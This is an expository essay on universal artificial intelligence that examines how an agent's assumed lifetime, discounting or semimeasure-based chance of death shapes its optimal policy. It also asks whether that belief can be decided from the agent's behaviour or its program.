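# Whether an agent's belief in its own mortality can be decided from its behaviour

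## Agents, lifetimes and the question of decidability

A reinforcement learning agent is a system that acts and tries to collect as much reward as it can. To do that, it needs some assumption about how long it has. An agent that expects a thousand more steps may do well to spend the first hundred on preparation, while one that expects only two should take whatever reward is immediately available. Some agents plan up to a last step, after which no reward counts for them, and others plan as if they will never stop. Asking whether an observer can tell which kind an agent is, by watching it or by reading its program, raises questions about both rational choice and the limits of computation.

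The natural setting for this question is universal artificial intelligence, a mathematical theory of ideal agents that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the 2000s. Its central object is AIXI, an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate but that no computer can run exactly. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) lists "How does mortality affect decisions and actions?" among the philosophical questions that research on machine intelligence raises.

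### Actions, percepts and policies

The agent and its environment interact in steps. In step k the agent outputs an action $a_k$, then the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The reward can be zero in most steps. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far.

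A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. This includes histories that never occur, even those the agent could never bring about because they contain actions it would not take. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept after each history and action. These probabilities may depend on anything the agent has done so far, but not on what it will do later.

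In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) represents a deterministic agent and its environment as two Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machines share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts, and each also has a work tape that the other cannot read. An observer who sees only the shared tapes can see the history of actions and percepts, but not the computation that produced it.

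### The AIXI rule

AIXI chooses its action in step k by a formula that Hutter fits on one line. With $a_{1:m}$ for the actions from step 1 to step m, and $e_{1:m}$ for the percepts, it comes to this:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,e_{1:m} = U(q,\,a_{1:m})} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment and outputs a sequence of percepts when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum runs over the programs that reproduce the percepts AIXI has already received and then continue with one particular future. Each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple hypotheses dominate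 the sum. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when a new percept contradicts them.

The square bracket contains the rewards from the present step to step m, all weighted equally, and $r_{m+1}$ is absent. To its left, maximisation over actions alternates with averaging over percepts. AIXI in effect works backwards from step m. It finds the best last action for every history that could lead up to that step, then uses those results to find the best action in step m−1, and so on back to the present. The "arg max" at the front picks out the action with the highest expected total.

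The number m is AIXI's lifetime. It sets both how many rewards the agent adds up and how many steps deep it searches. Since m is the same in every step, the agent has m−k+1 rewards left to plan for in step k, one fewer with each step.

AIXI is strictly a family of agents, one for each choice of lifetime m and universal machine U. The dependence on U looks serious, because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that for an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal machine whose weighting of programs leaves AIXI indifferent between all actions. The "arg max" leaves a smaller choice open. When two actions tie for the highest value, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, let the agent take either. Two agents with the same lifetime and the same beliefs can therefore act differently, so an observer who sees two agents act differently has not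 yet learned anything about how long they plan for.

AIμ is the same agent without the ignorance. It knows the true environment μ from the beginning, and its rule puts μ where AIXI has the sum over programs:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m]\; \mu(e_k \dots e_m \mid \text{history},\, a_k \dots a_m)$$

AIμ has nothing to learn about how its environment works, so it never explores for that purpose. This makes the effect of lifetime easier to isolate in AIμ than in AIXI. If two AIμ agents in the same environment choose differently, and neither is breaking a tie between equally good actions, the difference is due to their lifetimes, m. AIXI's lifetime also affects the value of exploring, and its hypotheses about the environment change as it acts.

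### Discount functions

A finite lifetime is one way of weighting future rewards. A discount function gives each time step t a non-negative weight $\gamma_t$, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of its rewards. Leike and Hutter require the weights to add up to a finite number. They treat a lifetime m as a special case, with weight 1 for every step up to m and 0 afterwards.

The best-known alternative is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as a reward now. The weights shrink but never reach zero, so this agent has no last step.

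Discounting is useful because an agent that sums an endless stream of rewards at full weight may be unable to compare policies. For example, a policy that earns 1 in every step and a policy that earns 1 in every second step both have infinite total reward. Hutter assumes a finite lifetime m throughout the 2003 paper, partly to avoid such problems. Below, a mortal agent is one that maximises undiscounted reward up to a fixed finite m, and an immortal agent is one that plans as if the interaction never ends.

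### What an observer may have

An observer might have a record of one finite history of what the agent did and received. The observer might instead know the agent's whole policy, which gives its response to every history, including those that never occurred. Or the observer might have the agent's program.

Even in tiny worlds, a record of an agent's behaviour reveals only a small part of its policy. An agent that has two possible actions and two possible percepts, and acts three times, could face one history before its first action (the empty one), four before its second and sixteen before its third. A policy for three steps therefore has 21 entries, and there are $2^{21}$ such policies, about 2.1 million. A record of three steps fills in three of the entries, and 262,144 policies still fit it. Some of the remaining entries concern situations that the agent would never get itself into, so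 an observer can learn them only by placing the agent there, if that is possible.

A program is a finite text that determines a policy, since running it on any history gives the action. But a policy doesn't determine its program, because infinitely many programs compute any computable policy. For example, anyone can add a line that has no effect, or replace one method of calculation with a slower one that gives the same answers. A program may contain a variable called "lifetime" that influences nothing, or behave exactly like a lifetime-m planner without having such a variable.

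A program does not always define a policy, because on some histories it may run forever without outputting an action. Hutter therefore treats the agent's machine as computing a partial function, which may have no value for some inputs. A policy in the full sense gives an action for every history.

### Decidable, semi-decidable, and the halting problem

A question with many cases is decidable if a single procedure stops and gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. For example, whether a program stops within a thousand steps is decidable, because we can run it for a thousand steps and see whether it stops.

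Without the limit, halting is semi-decidable, which means that running a program will eventually confirm that it halts if it does, but may never give an answer if it doesn't. For example, suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If there is such a number, anyone who runs the program for long enough will see it stop. If there is none, the program runs for ever, and no amount of waiting can show that it will never stop.

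The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and always correctly determines whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. To see why, suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

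This result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it does not put any particular program beyond understanding. A mathematician may well prove that the program searching through the even numbers never stops, or find the number at which it does. For one program with one input, a trivial procedure gets the answer right, because either the procedure that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is correct. The difficulty is knowing which one, and finding a method that also works for other programs.

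AIXI shows the same gap. Leike and Hutter point out that for any fixed lifetime m, only finitely many policies differ over the first m steps, so some program prints a finite table of all AIXI's choices. But they also prove that, for at least some universal machines U, no single program returns the right policy for every m given as input. Hutter had described AIXI's actions as limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the correct action, but never signals that it has settled. Leike and Hutter establish this for a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best. Their bound for the exact agent is weaker because it is hard to determine that two actions are exactly equal in value, even though choosing between them is easy once they are known to be equal. AIμ is more tractable, because a program can calculate its policy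 when there are finitely many actions and percepts, the lifetime is finite and μ is computable.

### An argument that belief in mortality is undecidable

These pieces suggest an argument about the agent's expected lifetime:

1. A rational agent's policy depends on the lifetime it assumes.
2. A belief in mortality therefore shows, or fails to show, in some environment.
3. The belief is a non-trivial property of the agent's program: some programs have it and some lack it.
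4. So, by Rice's theorem, it is undecidable whether an agent believes that it is mortal.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result from halting to every non-trivial property that depends only on what function a program computes.

Several works make arguments like steps 3 and 4 about other properties. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) does so for alignment, which it represents as a judge function that accepts or rejects a model's outputs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives the example of identifying the functions that "intelligent moral machines" compute. A forum post, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, extends the claim to any non-trivial property that one agent might look for in another agent's source code.

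Rice's theorem is about functions from inputs to outputs, whereas an agent interacts with a task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) handles this difference by taking a coded task and a string of random bits as the input and the resulting history as the output. Running the agent on the task either produces a history or never finishes, so the whole interaction is a partial function that a program computes, and the theorem applies to it.

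None of these properties is a belief about death. *Survival Strategies* (2008) is closer to the subject because it applies Rice's theorem to the survival of intelligent systems. But it addresses whether such a system will halt, not whether the system believes it will, and an agent can run for much longer or shorter than it expects.

The four steps depend heavily on how their words are read. "Depends", in step 1, could mean that every change of lifetime alters the policy in every environment, or only that some change alters it in some environment. "Rational" does not specify what the agent wants or what it believes about its environment, and the choice of U has already shown how much those beliefs can matter. In step 2, a belief might "show" whenever two whole policies differ, or only when the difference appears in a record that somebody could collect in practice. It also matters whether the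 observer may choose the environment.

"Property of the program" can mean a property of the text, such as whether it contains a line that sets m to 1000, or a property that depends only on the function the program computes, which computer scientists call extensional. Whether a property is "non-trivial" depends on the class of programs being considered. A property may hold for some programs and not others, yet hold for every member of a narrower class, such as the planners from a single workshop. "Undecidable" can mean that no single method works for all programs or, in a looser everyday sense, that an observer can't decide about a particular agent.

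Of the terms in the question, "belief in mortality" has the most meanings. In the AIXI formula, the lifetime m is a parameter of the planner, and the agent has no belief about it. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead locate the belief in the agent's model of the world. If the model's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1, they interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls agents "eternal" if their interaction with the environment never halts, and proposes a framework of "mortal" agents with a special percept that marks termination. Discounting adds another meaning, because Hutter notes that a survival probability of γ per step is a reason to discount geometrically by γ. Suppose one agent is certain that it will live forever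 but values a reward 1% less for each step of delay, while another values all rewards equally but expects a 1% chance of death at each step. Both multiply a reward t steps away by $0.99^t$.

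## What it means for an agent to expect its own death

An assumption about mortality can be part of an agent's goal or part of its model of the world. A lifetime m and a discount factor γ are part of the goal. They are not predictions, so no observation could refute them. An agent with m = 100 may be certain that its environment will still send percepts in step 101, but it gives the rewards in them no weight. A chance of death is part of the world model. It is a prediction, so it can be right or wrong, it can depend on what the agent does, and an agent that learns can revise it.

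An agent that maximises expected reward combines goal and model by multiplication. If a plan may bring a reward r in step k, its contribution to the value of the plan is

$$\gamma_k \times P(\text{the agent receives } r \text{ in step } k) \times r$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the weight that the goal gives to step k. Halving the weight and halving the probability have the same effect on this product. An observer who sees only which plan the agent prefers will therefore have trouble telling whether the agent doubts that it will be there to receive a reward or simply cares less about it.

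### Probabilities that fall short of 1

An ordinary probability distribution over the next percept sums to 1, which leaves no room for the possibility that no percept will come. A semimeasure has that room. It assigns to every finite sequence of percepts x a number ν(x) between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent's percepts start with x, and it has to satisfy only

$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_{e} \nu(xe)$$

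where xe is the sequence x followed by one more percept e. If both sides are equal for every x, and the empty sequence has probability 1, then ν is an ordinary probability measure. In an environment the probabilities also depend on the agent's actions. Suppose that after some history and action, an environment gives probability 0.6 to a percept with reward 1 and probability 0.3 to a percept with reward 0. The missing 0.1 is the semimeasure loss at that point:

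$$L_\nu = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid \text{history},\, a_t)$$

AIXI's mixture of hypotheses has this kind of gap because some of the hypotheses are programs that stop producing percepts. For example, a mixture might contain two programs, each with weight 1/2. One prints 1 forever, and the other prints a single 1 and then runs forever without printing anything else. The mixture gives probability 1 to a first percept of 1, but only 1/2 to a second. The remaining 1/2 is the weight of the second program.

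To leave the silent program out and give its share to the other one, a designer would have to know that the silent program will never print again, which is a form of the halting problem. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures, so the mixture has to include those that don't.

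Repairs exist, but they make the mixture harder to compute. A program can approximate each probability in the original mixture from below, by running all the hypotheses in parallel and adding the weight of each one once it has printed the sequence in question. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, analysed how the repairs affect Solomonoff's prior, the corresponding mixture for an observer who predicts a sequence without acting on it. Normalisation rescales the predictions at each step so that they sum to 1. The result is still limit-computable, but a program can no longer approximate it from below. Another repair keeps only the programs that print forever, and for at least some universal machines the resulting mixture is not even limit-computable.

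### Missing probability as a chance of death

Semimeasures entered the theory for these technical reasons, but Martin and colleagues argue that they are also a good model of death. A policy takes as its input a history that ends with a percept. If the environment returns no percept after the action $a_t$, the policy has no input for the next step and the interaction halts. Martin and colleagues define this as the agent's death in step $t$. The probability of death is the semimeasure loss, so the agent in the example above has a 10% chance of dying.

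The definition can represent any sequence of death probabilities, and for each sequence infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses. It is also coherent as probability theory, because every semimeasure corresponds to an ordinary probability measure over histories that may be finite or infinite. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the loss after a sequence x is then the probability that the history ends with x.

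Death can also appear in a model whose probabilities always sum to 1. In that case the agent enters a death state, where the environment sends it the same percept in every step, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues connect the two pictures in their Theorem 5. They take any environment μ and construct a second environment μ′ as follows:

- μ′ has one additional percept, the death percept $e^d$, with reward 0.
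- Every other percept keeps the probability it had in μ.
- The death percept gets the probability that was missing in μ.
- Once the death percept has occurred, it has probability 1 in every later step.

The probabilities in μ′ sum to 1, because the death percept adds 0.1 to the 0.6 + 0.3 in μ. The theorem is that every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ. To prove this, we can write the value as a sum over all future steps k and all percept sequences up to step k, where each term is the reward in step k times the step's weight and the sequence's probability. Sequences without a death percept have the same probability in both environments. All the others end with the death percept, so the reward in their last step is 0 and they add nothing to the sum. The sum for μ′ therefore equals the sum for μ.

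Suppose the agent can expect a further reward of 5 if it survives the present step. In μ, its expected total reward is 0.6 × (1 + 5) + 0.3 × (0 + 5) = 5.1. μ′ adds a term for the death state, 0.1 × (0 + 0), which leaves the total at 5.1.

Since every policy keeps its value, the best policy stays the same, and an agent that believes "my percepts will end" makes the same choices as one that believes "I will go on forever at reward 0", as long as they break ties in the same way. The second agent, which expects an endless death state, is immortal in the sense of the previous section because it plans as if its interaction with the environment never ends. The same policy can therefore belong to an agent that expects to die and to one that expects to live forever.

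One small formal difference is that only the agent that believes in μ′ has a policy with entries for histories that contain the death percept. But all actions in the death state are worth 0, so these entries can be anything, and we can't infer from them what the agent expected beforehand.

The theorem also shows that an agent whose model is a semimeasure acts as if death had a reward of exactly 0, even if that number appears nowhere in its program. Whether 0 is a bad outcome depends on the other rewards, and an agent whose rewards are all negative will seek death. Martin and colleagues note that an agent can reason effectively about death without representing it explicitly.

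### Discounting as random death

The previous section ended with two agents that both multiply a reward t steps away by $0.99^t$, one because it is impatient and the other because it might die. To see in general why they agree, suppose that an agent survives each step with probability γ, whatever it does, and let N be the number of steps it lives. It receives the reward in step k only if it has survived the k−1 steps before, which has probability $\gamma^{k-1}$. If it adds up its rewards at full weight until it dies, it can expect a total of

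$$E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k\right] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(N \ge k)\, E[r_k] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} E[r_k]$$

Here $E[r_k]$ is the expected reward in step k if the agent is still alive. The sum on the right is also the value of the same policy to an agent that is certain to live forever and discounts by γ. *The Expected Discounted Sum Return Function* (Mansour, 1999) proves the equality for bounded rewards. It also gives a version in which the agent enters a death state, called a "black hole", with probability 1−γ in each step and receives reward 0 from then on. *Death and discounting* (Shwartz, 2001) describes the discount factor as a model of a random time horizon.

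With γ = 0.99, the agent lives for 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps on average. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, which is below one half because a few very long lives pull up the average. Half of such agents die within 69 steps, and about 0.7% survive 500.

A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100 to this agent, to the discounting agent, and to a mortal agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps. The value for the fixed-lifetime agent matches the other two only by coincidence in this example. A single reward of 10 in step 101 is worth about 3.7 to the agent that may die and to the discounting agent, but nothing to the agent with the fixed lifetime.

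But a fixed lifetime can also be represented as a belief in the world model. Take an agent that gives all rewards full weight and is certain that its percepts will stop after step m. Its probability of being alive is 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards, which matches the weights that an agent with lifetime m gives to rewards. The same holds for any discount function whose weights start at 1, never rise and approach 0, because such weights are the survival probabilities of some random lifetime. A planner with m = 1000 in its code and an agent that is certain it will die after step 1000 will rank all policies in the same order.

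The opposite translation, from a belief in death to a discount function, often fails. A weight $\gamma_k$ depends only on the time step, so it cannot express the belief that walking off a cliff is fatal and staying away from it is safe. Theorem 5 still covers such a belief, since the death probabilities in μ can depend on the whole history and the present action. A belief in death is therefore more general than a lifetime or a discount factor, but it always has a counterpart in which the agent lives forever and gets nothing.

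These equivalences concern only expected totals. Feinberg and Fei (2009), in *An Inequality for Variances of the Discounted Rewards*, prove that the variance of the total reward is never larger under discounting than under random death, and is usually smaller. With a reward of 1 in every step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total is always 100. The total for an agent that may die has the same average but a standard deviation of about 99.5, since some lives last a few steps and others several hundred. A risk-averse agent would treat the two cases differently, but AIXI and AIμ don't, because they maximise only the expected total.

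Shwartz also shows that a goal that adds up several discounted sums, each with its own discount factor, in general models a process with partial information rather than an agent with several time scales. For example, an agent that puts half its weight on γ = 0.9 and half on γ = 0.99 makes the same choices as one that does not discount but thinks its chance of surviving each step is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99. The second agent at first puts its chance of surviving the next step at 0.945. If it is still alive 50 steps later, its estimate has risen to 0.989, because it would be unlikely to survive that long if the chance were 0.9. So an agent whose discounting becomes less steep over time may have an odd preference, or it may be learning that it is safer than it first thought.

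### What happens to rewards received before death

The argument for Theorem 5 assumes that an agent keeps what it earned before it died. This seems too obvious to mention, but the standard definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon did not work that way. Leike and Hutter compared that definition, the iterative value function, with an alternative, the recursive value function. Both evaluate a policy in an environment ν, and Γ is the sum of all the weights $\gamma_k$. At the start of a history, the iterative value is

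$$V_{\text{iter}} = \frac{1}{\Gamma} \lim_{n\to\infty} \sum_{e_{1:n}} (\gamma_1 r_1 + \dots + \gamma_n r_n)\; \nu(e_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

and the recursive value is

$$V_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \sum_{e_{1:k}} \gamma_k r_k\; \nu(e_{1:k} \mid a_{1:k})$$

(The letters V and W stand for these functions in the literature, but Leike and Hutter swapped them between their 2015 and 2017 papers, so the subscripts here are safer.)

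The recursive and iterative values multiply rewards by different probabilities. The recursive value multiplies the reward in step k by the probability of the percepts up to step k. It is called recursive because one can also compute it as the reward now plus the value of whatever comes next. The iterative value adds up the rewards of a history of n steps, multiplies the total by the probability of that whole history, and then takes the limit as n goes to infinity. A history that ends after step 5 has probability 0 for every n above 5, so the iterative value excludes even the rewards from its first five steps.

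Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action a gives reward 1, and then the history ends. Action b gives reward 0.3, and then reward 0 forever. After action a, the one-step history with reward 1 has probability 1 and every longer history has probability 0, so the action's recursive value is $\gamma_1/\Gamma$ but its iterative value is 0. After action b the history never ends, and both definitions give $0.3\,\gamma_1/\Gamma$. An agent that uses the recursive value therefore takes action a and gets reward 1, while one that uses the iterative value takes action b and gets 0.3.

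Leike and Hutter prove that any positive number can replace 0.3, so an agent that maximises the iterative value may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward it could have had. The two definitions agree whenever the environment is a probability measure, since its histories never end. The distinction therefore does not matter for AIμ if μ is a measure, but it does for AIXI, whose mixture is never a measure.

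Theorem 5 does not hold under the changed definition. In the death-state version of the example, action a gives reward 1 and then leads to reward 0 forever. Every history now continues, so the iterative value of action a rises from 0 to $\gamma_1/\Gamma$ and the agent switches from b to a. This agent does distinguish between its percepts ending and its percepts continuing forever with reward 0, and an observer could see the difference in its choice.

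An agent that uses the iterative value takes account of its possible death, which it treats as cancelling every reward it has ever received. Leike and Hutter describe this value as conditioning on surviving forever, but that does not mean the agent is sure it will survive. Suppose a third action, c, gives a reward of 0.5, after which the history ends with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues at reward 0. An agent that was sure of surviving would value c at 0.5 and prefer it to b, and so would an agent that uses the recursive value. (All values here are in units of $\gamma_1/\Gamma$.) The iterative value of c is only 0.25, because the history that ends in death contributes nothing, so an agent that uses this value chooses b.

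The one-line formula for AIXI in the previous section has the same feature on a finite scale. It multiplies the whole sum of rewards by the weight of the programs that produce percepts all the way to step m. A program that stops earlier contributes nothing, not even the rewards it had already produced. If a planner of this type knew it faced the choice between a and b, it would take a with m = 1 and b with any longer lifetime, whereas with the recursive value it would take a whatever its lifetime.

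The iterative definition came first because it was the natural way to adapt the search methods of game-playing programs to environments that involve chance. By 2017, Leike and Hutter had rewritten their results in terms of the recursive value, which they call "arguably the correct one". One argument for it is that an agent using it maximises expected reward. The other is that, with an infinite horizon, a nearly optimal AIXI is limit-computable if it uses the recursive value, but for some universal machines it is not if it uses the iterative value. This is because, under the iterative value, whether a reward counts may depend on whether a history goes on forever, which no finite computation can confirm.

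Neither argument depends on whether a missing percept really is a death. Leike and Hutter say informally that the environment has "ended", but they decline to discuss whether it is reasonable to assume that an environment could end.

### Missing probability as ignorance

When a hypothesis stops making predictions, this can be taken literally to mean that the history ends there. Wyeth and Hutter offer another interpretation, in which the world continues but the hypothesis is defective and can no longer help predict it. On this view, the missing probability measures the agent's ignorance about what it will see next.

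The mathematical tool for this is a credal set, the set of probability distributions compatible with what the agent knows. In the example with probabilities 0.6 for reward 1 and 0.3 for reward 0, the missing 0.1 could belong to either percept or be divided between them. The credal set therefore contains every distribution in which the probability of reward 1 is between 0.6 and 0.7.

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for making decisions, because a policy no longer has a single expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For rewards that are never negative, it goes through all possible levels b, takes the probability that the semimeasure definitely assigns to a total of at least b, and adds up the results:

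$$\int_0^\infty \nu(\text{total reward} \ge b)\, db$$

In the example, the semimeasure definitely assigns 0.6 to a reward of at least b for every b between 0 and 1, and 0 to any higher reward, so the integral is 0.6. For semimeasures like this one, the integral always equals the lowest expected reward in the credal set. The rule is therefore pessimistic, in that it gives the missing probability to whichever continuation would be worst for the agent.

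If the possible rewards include 0 and none of them is negative, the worst continuation is reward 0 forever, which is equivalent to the death state. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals the recursive value, provided the set of rewards is finite. An agent that has no idea what happens next and prepares for the worst therefore has the same preferences as an agent that expects to die. In this range of rewards, which is the usual one for AIXI, behaviour that looks like a belief in mortality is not evidence for that belief over pessimistic ignorance.

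The readings separate when 0 is not a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 pays 1 and is safe, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history instead of paying. The weight of step t is $2^{-t}$, so the weights sum to 1. They calculate that always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 on the death reading, against 1 for always taking action 1, and note that the Choquet integral for action 2 must be higher than 2/3 because the lowest reward is 1. Working it out gives 4/3, enough to reverse the choice. Normalisation and the iterative value supply two further answers:

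| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with earlier rewards kept (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, with earlier rewards cancelled (iterative value) | 1 | 0 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst (Choquet integral) | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation, which rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 | 1 | 2 |

All four rows use the same environment, rewards and semimeasure. An agent that expects death takes the safe action, while one that is merely ignorant takes action 2. The worst outcome the ignorant agent can imagine is a reward of 1 per step, which is no worse than what action 1 offers.

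Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the two agents act alike again. Action 1 now gives a reward of 0, and action 2 gives a reward of 1 if the agent survives. Always taking action 2 is worth 1/3 on both readings and always taking action 1 is worth 0, so both agents take action 2. The pessimist also took action 2 before the subtraction, which lowers the value of all its options equally because each distribution in its credal set sums to 1. The agent that expects death switches to action 2 because the implicit reward of death stayed at 0 while all the other rewards fell by 1.

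The disagreement is sharper when rewards can be negative. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, death ends the losses, whereas the worst continuation is a reward of −1 forever. The pessimist therefore avoids the gaps in its model that the other agent would welcome.

These results weaken the death reading without refuting it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and there is little reason to expect it to, since the loss comes from programs that stop producing output. Their alternative also has a computational advantage. A program can approximate the optimal Choquet value from below under fairly mild conditions, which is not generally possible for the value on the death reading once rewards can be negative. But they call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. Without the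 pessimism, ignorance no longer has the same effect as a chance of death, even in the usual range of rewards. The death reading also allows for goals that theirs can't represent, because a designer can assign any value to a history that ends.

For an observer who can read the program, the semimeasure alone is therefore poor evidence of a belief in death. An agent from any row of the table could have the same mixture, with the same losses, in its program. To find out whether the agent treats those losses as its own death, the observer would have to look at the rule that turns the probabilities into values.

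## How the assumed lifetime changes the best policy

An agent's lifetime affects its choices through the value it gives to the steps it has left. For AIμ with lifetime m, Hutter defines the best expected total from step k onwards by

$$V_k(\text{history}) = \max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \left[\, r_k + V_{k+1}(\text{history},\, a_k e_k) \,\right] \mu(e_k \mid \text{history},\, a_k), \qquad V_{m+1} = 0$$

The lifetime appears only in the second equation, which sets the value of everything after step m to zero. In step m the bracket therefore contains only $r_m$, and the agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. It plans all earlier steps by working backwards from step m.

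### Investment near the end of life

Suppose an agent can either perform in each step, which gives a reward equal to its skill, or practise, which gives no reward but raises its skill by 1. Its skill starts at 1. If the agent has n steps left, including the present one, and its skill is L, then by practising now it gives up a reward of L and adds 1 to the reward from each of n−1 later performances. Practice is therefore worthwhile as long as n−1 is greater than L.

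With a lifetime of 9, the agent practises for four steps and then performs for five steps at skill 5, for a total of 25. With a lifetime of 19, it practises for nine steps and then earns 10 in each of the remaining ten, for a total of 100. After four steps the two agents have identical histories, skills and beliefs, but in step 5 one starts to perform and the other keeps practising. Neither would practise in its last step, however little effort it took, because it would have no later step in which to use the skill.

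The assumed lifetime doesn't change the best policy if present actions don't affect later opportunities. In Hutter's example, an agent has to predict the next bit of a sequence and gets reward 1 for each correct guess. A guess doesn't change the rest of the sequence, so AIμ picks the more probable bit whatever its lifetime. In a series of independent chess games, the agent's lifetime doesn't affect its moves either, as long as that lifetime extends to the end of the current game.

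### Working for a holiday

In a paragraph headed "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work. Its reward is 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday. The length of the holiday is the square of the number of days worked, so one long stretch of work earns more holiday than the same number of days split into shorter stretches. An agent that alternates between two days of work and four days off is on holiday for only two thirds of its life.

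The work-and-holiday environment below is a once-only version of this example. The agent works for s steps without reward, then collects reward 1 for s² steps, and then gets nothing more. With lifetime m, its total is s² if the whole holiday fits into its life, and otherwise the m−s steps that remain after work. It does best when the holiday ends exactly in its last step, so that s + s² = m:

| Lifetime m | Steps of work s | Total reward s² | Share of life on holiday |
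|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |

With a lifetime of 12, two steps of work would earn 4. Four steps would earn 8, because the agent would die halfway through a 16-step holiday.

In the work-and-holiday environment, an agent with a longer finite lifetime works longer but also spends a larger share of its life on holiday. Hutter defines an immortal agent as one that, in each step, takes an action that agents with arbitrarily long lifetimes would choose in that step. Every agent with a lifetime of at least t + t² works in step t, so the immortal agent works in every step and its total reward is 0. Hutter calls this "obviously the worst possible behavior". He expects AIXI to fail in the same way once it has learned the rule that links work to holiday.

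### Why there is no best time to stop

An agent that adds up all future rewards at full weight has no best policy here, so a better definition of the limit would not help. Stopping after s steps of work earns s², and stopping one step later earns 2s+1 more. Every plan to stop is therefore worse than a plan to stop later, and never stopping earns 0.

There can be no best policy even when the possible totals are bounded. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, the agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step in which it first takes action 1. No total can exceed 1, but waiting one more step always earns more, and waiting forever earns nothing. The agent can still get close to 1, since stopping in step 100 earns 0.99, whereas in the work-and-holiday environment no plan is even close to the best.

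Maximising average reward per step instead of the total also fails. Any plan to stop working earns a finite total, which averages 0 over an endless life, so all such plans tie with working forever. Hutter objects to averages in general because they don't reflect anything an agent does in a finite number of steps.

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives a condition under which a best policy exists. The value the agent can still expect after step t must approach 0 as t increases, uniformly across all policies. If the weights of all future steps add up to a finite number, every environment with bounded rewards meets this condition. Without discounting, the condition excludes environments such as the two above, in which a large reward can always lie further ahead.

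### Fixed, moving and discounted horizons

The horizon is the number of steps an agent looks ahead, and Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI. A fixed lifetime is the right horizon if the designer knows when the agent will stop. Often the designer doesn't know, because how long people are willing to run an agent depends on how good its outputs are.

Geometric discounting gives the work-and-holiday environment a best policy again without assuming a last step. For γ = 0.99, the discounted value of a plan is $0.99^s(1 - 0.99^{s^2})/0.01$, which is highest at s = 19, so the agent works for 19 steps and then takes 361 steps of holiday. But γ sets a time scale, just as m does. With γ = 0.999 the agent works for 70 steps, and as γ approaches 1 it postpones the holiday without limit, as it does when m grows.

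Another option is a moving horizon, where the agent always counts the next h rewards. If h = 12, in step 1 the agent sees steps 1 to 12 and plans to work for three steps, like the agent with lifetime 12. But when it reaches step 4, it sees steps 4 to 15. Starting its holiday now would earn it 9. If it works for one more step, its holiday will last 16 steps, of which 11 are in view, so it abandons its plan and works. In step 5 it stops working, because a holiday now fills all 12 steps in view.

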